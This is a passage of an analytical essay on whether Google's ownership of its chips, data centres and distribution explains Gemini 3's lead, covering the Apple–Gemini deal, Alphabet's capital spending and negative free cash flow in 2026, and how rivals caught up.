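Google's real costs are lower than its list prices, and many answers are shorter, but a free service on this scale still needs cheap chips or a smaller model. Google used both when it made Gemini 3 Flash the default in AI Mode.

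A large audience may help researchers decide what to improve, though it cannot directly raise a benchmark score. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu argues that developers have to put research into products to learn what people need. But this did not give Google an advantage over OpenAI, because ChatGPT had more users than the Gemini app.

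On 12 January 2026 Google gained access to an audience beyond its own products through a multi-year agreement with Apple. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), the companies said that Apple would base the next generation of its own AI models on Gemini. These models would help run a more personal version of Siri, due that year. Apple said it had chosen Google's technology "after careful evaluation" as "the most capable foundation". The features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud.

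Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their multiyear AI deal, but Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year (*Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri*, 2026). That is about 1% of what Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment in 2025, so the deal mattered more for Gemini's reach and reputation than for covering its costs.

Apple's agreement to use Gemini is evidence that the model was good, but also that scale is not enough. Like Google, Apple designs its own chips (though mainly for its devices), earns enormous profits and has a vast audience, yet it still needed a competitor's model. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, saw the deal as a sign of Apple's difficulties with AI and possible trouble for OpenAI.

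### Who pays for the expansion

In October 2025 Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year on capital expenditure, mainly data centres and equipment, according to Stocktwits' *Alphabet Crushes Q3*. That was about seven times the revenue OpenAI expected for the year. It was also far more than Google spent on Gemini, because the data centres also served Search, YouTube and cloud customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that TPU rentals by one of those customers, Anthropic, accounted for most of that summer's $49 billion increase in the value of Google Cloud's signed contracts.

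Alphabet could comfortably pay for all this itself when Gemini 3 came out, but a year later it could not. The figures in the table are from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

| Alphabet | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from its businesses | $48.4 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion |
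| Cash left over | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Share of cash spent on capital expenditure | 49% | 121% |

Alphabet covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter. In June, it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who wrote that Alphabet was now paying "with shareholders’ money instead of its own cash". Alphabet expects capital expenditure of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. Its commitments now total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

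Google is still in a much safer position than OpenAI. Its operating profit rose 30% in a year, and investors were willing to buy its shares and debt. OpenAI is a much smaller business that has made very large commitments. 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026) cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that OpenAI has committed to using about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030, including those already running. Anthropic's TPU agreement was worth tens of billions of dollars for well over a gigawatt, so 12 gigawatts would probably cost hundreds of billions.

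Google and OpenAI now both depend on investors to pay for their expansion, whereas in November 2025 only OpenAI did.

### Google had most of this in 2023

The strongest evidence against the full-stack argument is that Google had most of these advantages when it was behind, so those advantages alone cannot explain why it moved ahead in 2025. It had been using TPUs in its data centres for years, and it already owned Search and Android. In April 2023 SemiAnalysis credited Google with a cost advantage over Microsoft and Amazon in AI work. Google also trained every earlier Gemini model on TPUs, including those that trailed OpenAI's.

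Defenders of the argument can reply that the advantage grew. Patel and colleagues write that until 2023, Google designed TPUs mainly for the systems that choose search results and advertisements, which need less arithmetic for each piece of data than language models do. The next two generations suited language models much better, and the first doubled the chip's top speed without a newer manufacturing process. Alphabet's capital expenditure was also growing by over 80% a year when Gemini 3 came out. It takes time to turn new chips and buildings into a better model, so scale could have helped Google after a delay.

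Rivals caught up quickly without using chips of their own. Claude Opus 4.5 passed Gemini 3 Pro on some tests within six days, and GPT-5.2 matched it on the broad indexes within 23. OpenAI was not yet using its own chips, and Anthropic had none. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 partly on Google's TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. Both companies still used enormous amounts of computing power, so their success suggests that a company can rent the scale it needs, not that scale is unimportant.

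### Telling scale from skill and timing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much computation they used to train Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those figures would be the most useful evidence of how much scale contributed to Google's lead. Scale would be the obvious explanation if Google had used several times as much computation as the others, but its researchers would deserve most of the credit if the amounts were similar.

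Later models give some evidence of how much scale contributed. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and within three months the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 77%. That gain probably came largely from later training, where the choice of tasks and rewards matters a great deal, rather than from a new and larger pre-training run. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, and Google has not said how much it used.

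Timing partly explains Google's lead. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days after OpenAI's modest GPT-5.1 update, when customers were probably already testing GPT-5.2 or soon would be. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 a month earlier, the same Gemini model would have had no clear lead on Epoch AI's index. But timing does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which required better research, more computation or both.

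Google's spending doubled, but by November 2026 it had lost its lead to Anthropic and OpenAI, which held the top places on Epoch AI's index. This suggests that owning the full stack, including the chips, was not decisive. It is weaker evidence against the importance of having enough chips, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's access to computing power had also grown quickly.

Google has made its chips easier for others to get. TPUs now run in Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*), and Oracle has announced that it will rent them out. OpenAI plans to buy some, according to an unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, though both companies declined to comment. In early December Meta was close to leasing another 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years from Crux AI, which is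 backed by Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone (Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*).

Anthropic has gone furthest among the companies using Google's TPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments are tied to TPUs, according to the documents for its planned share sale. Google earns money from these deals even when a customer has the better model, but chips running Claude are not available for Gemini. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to be using more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.
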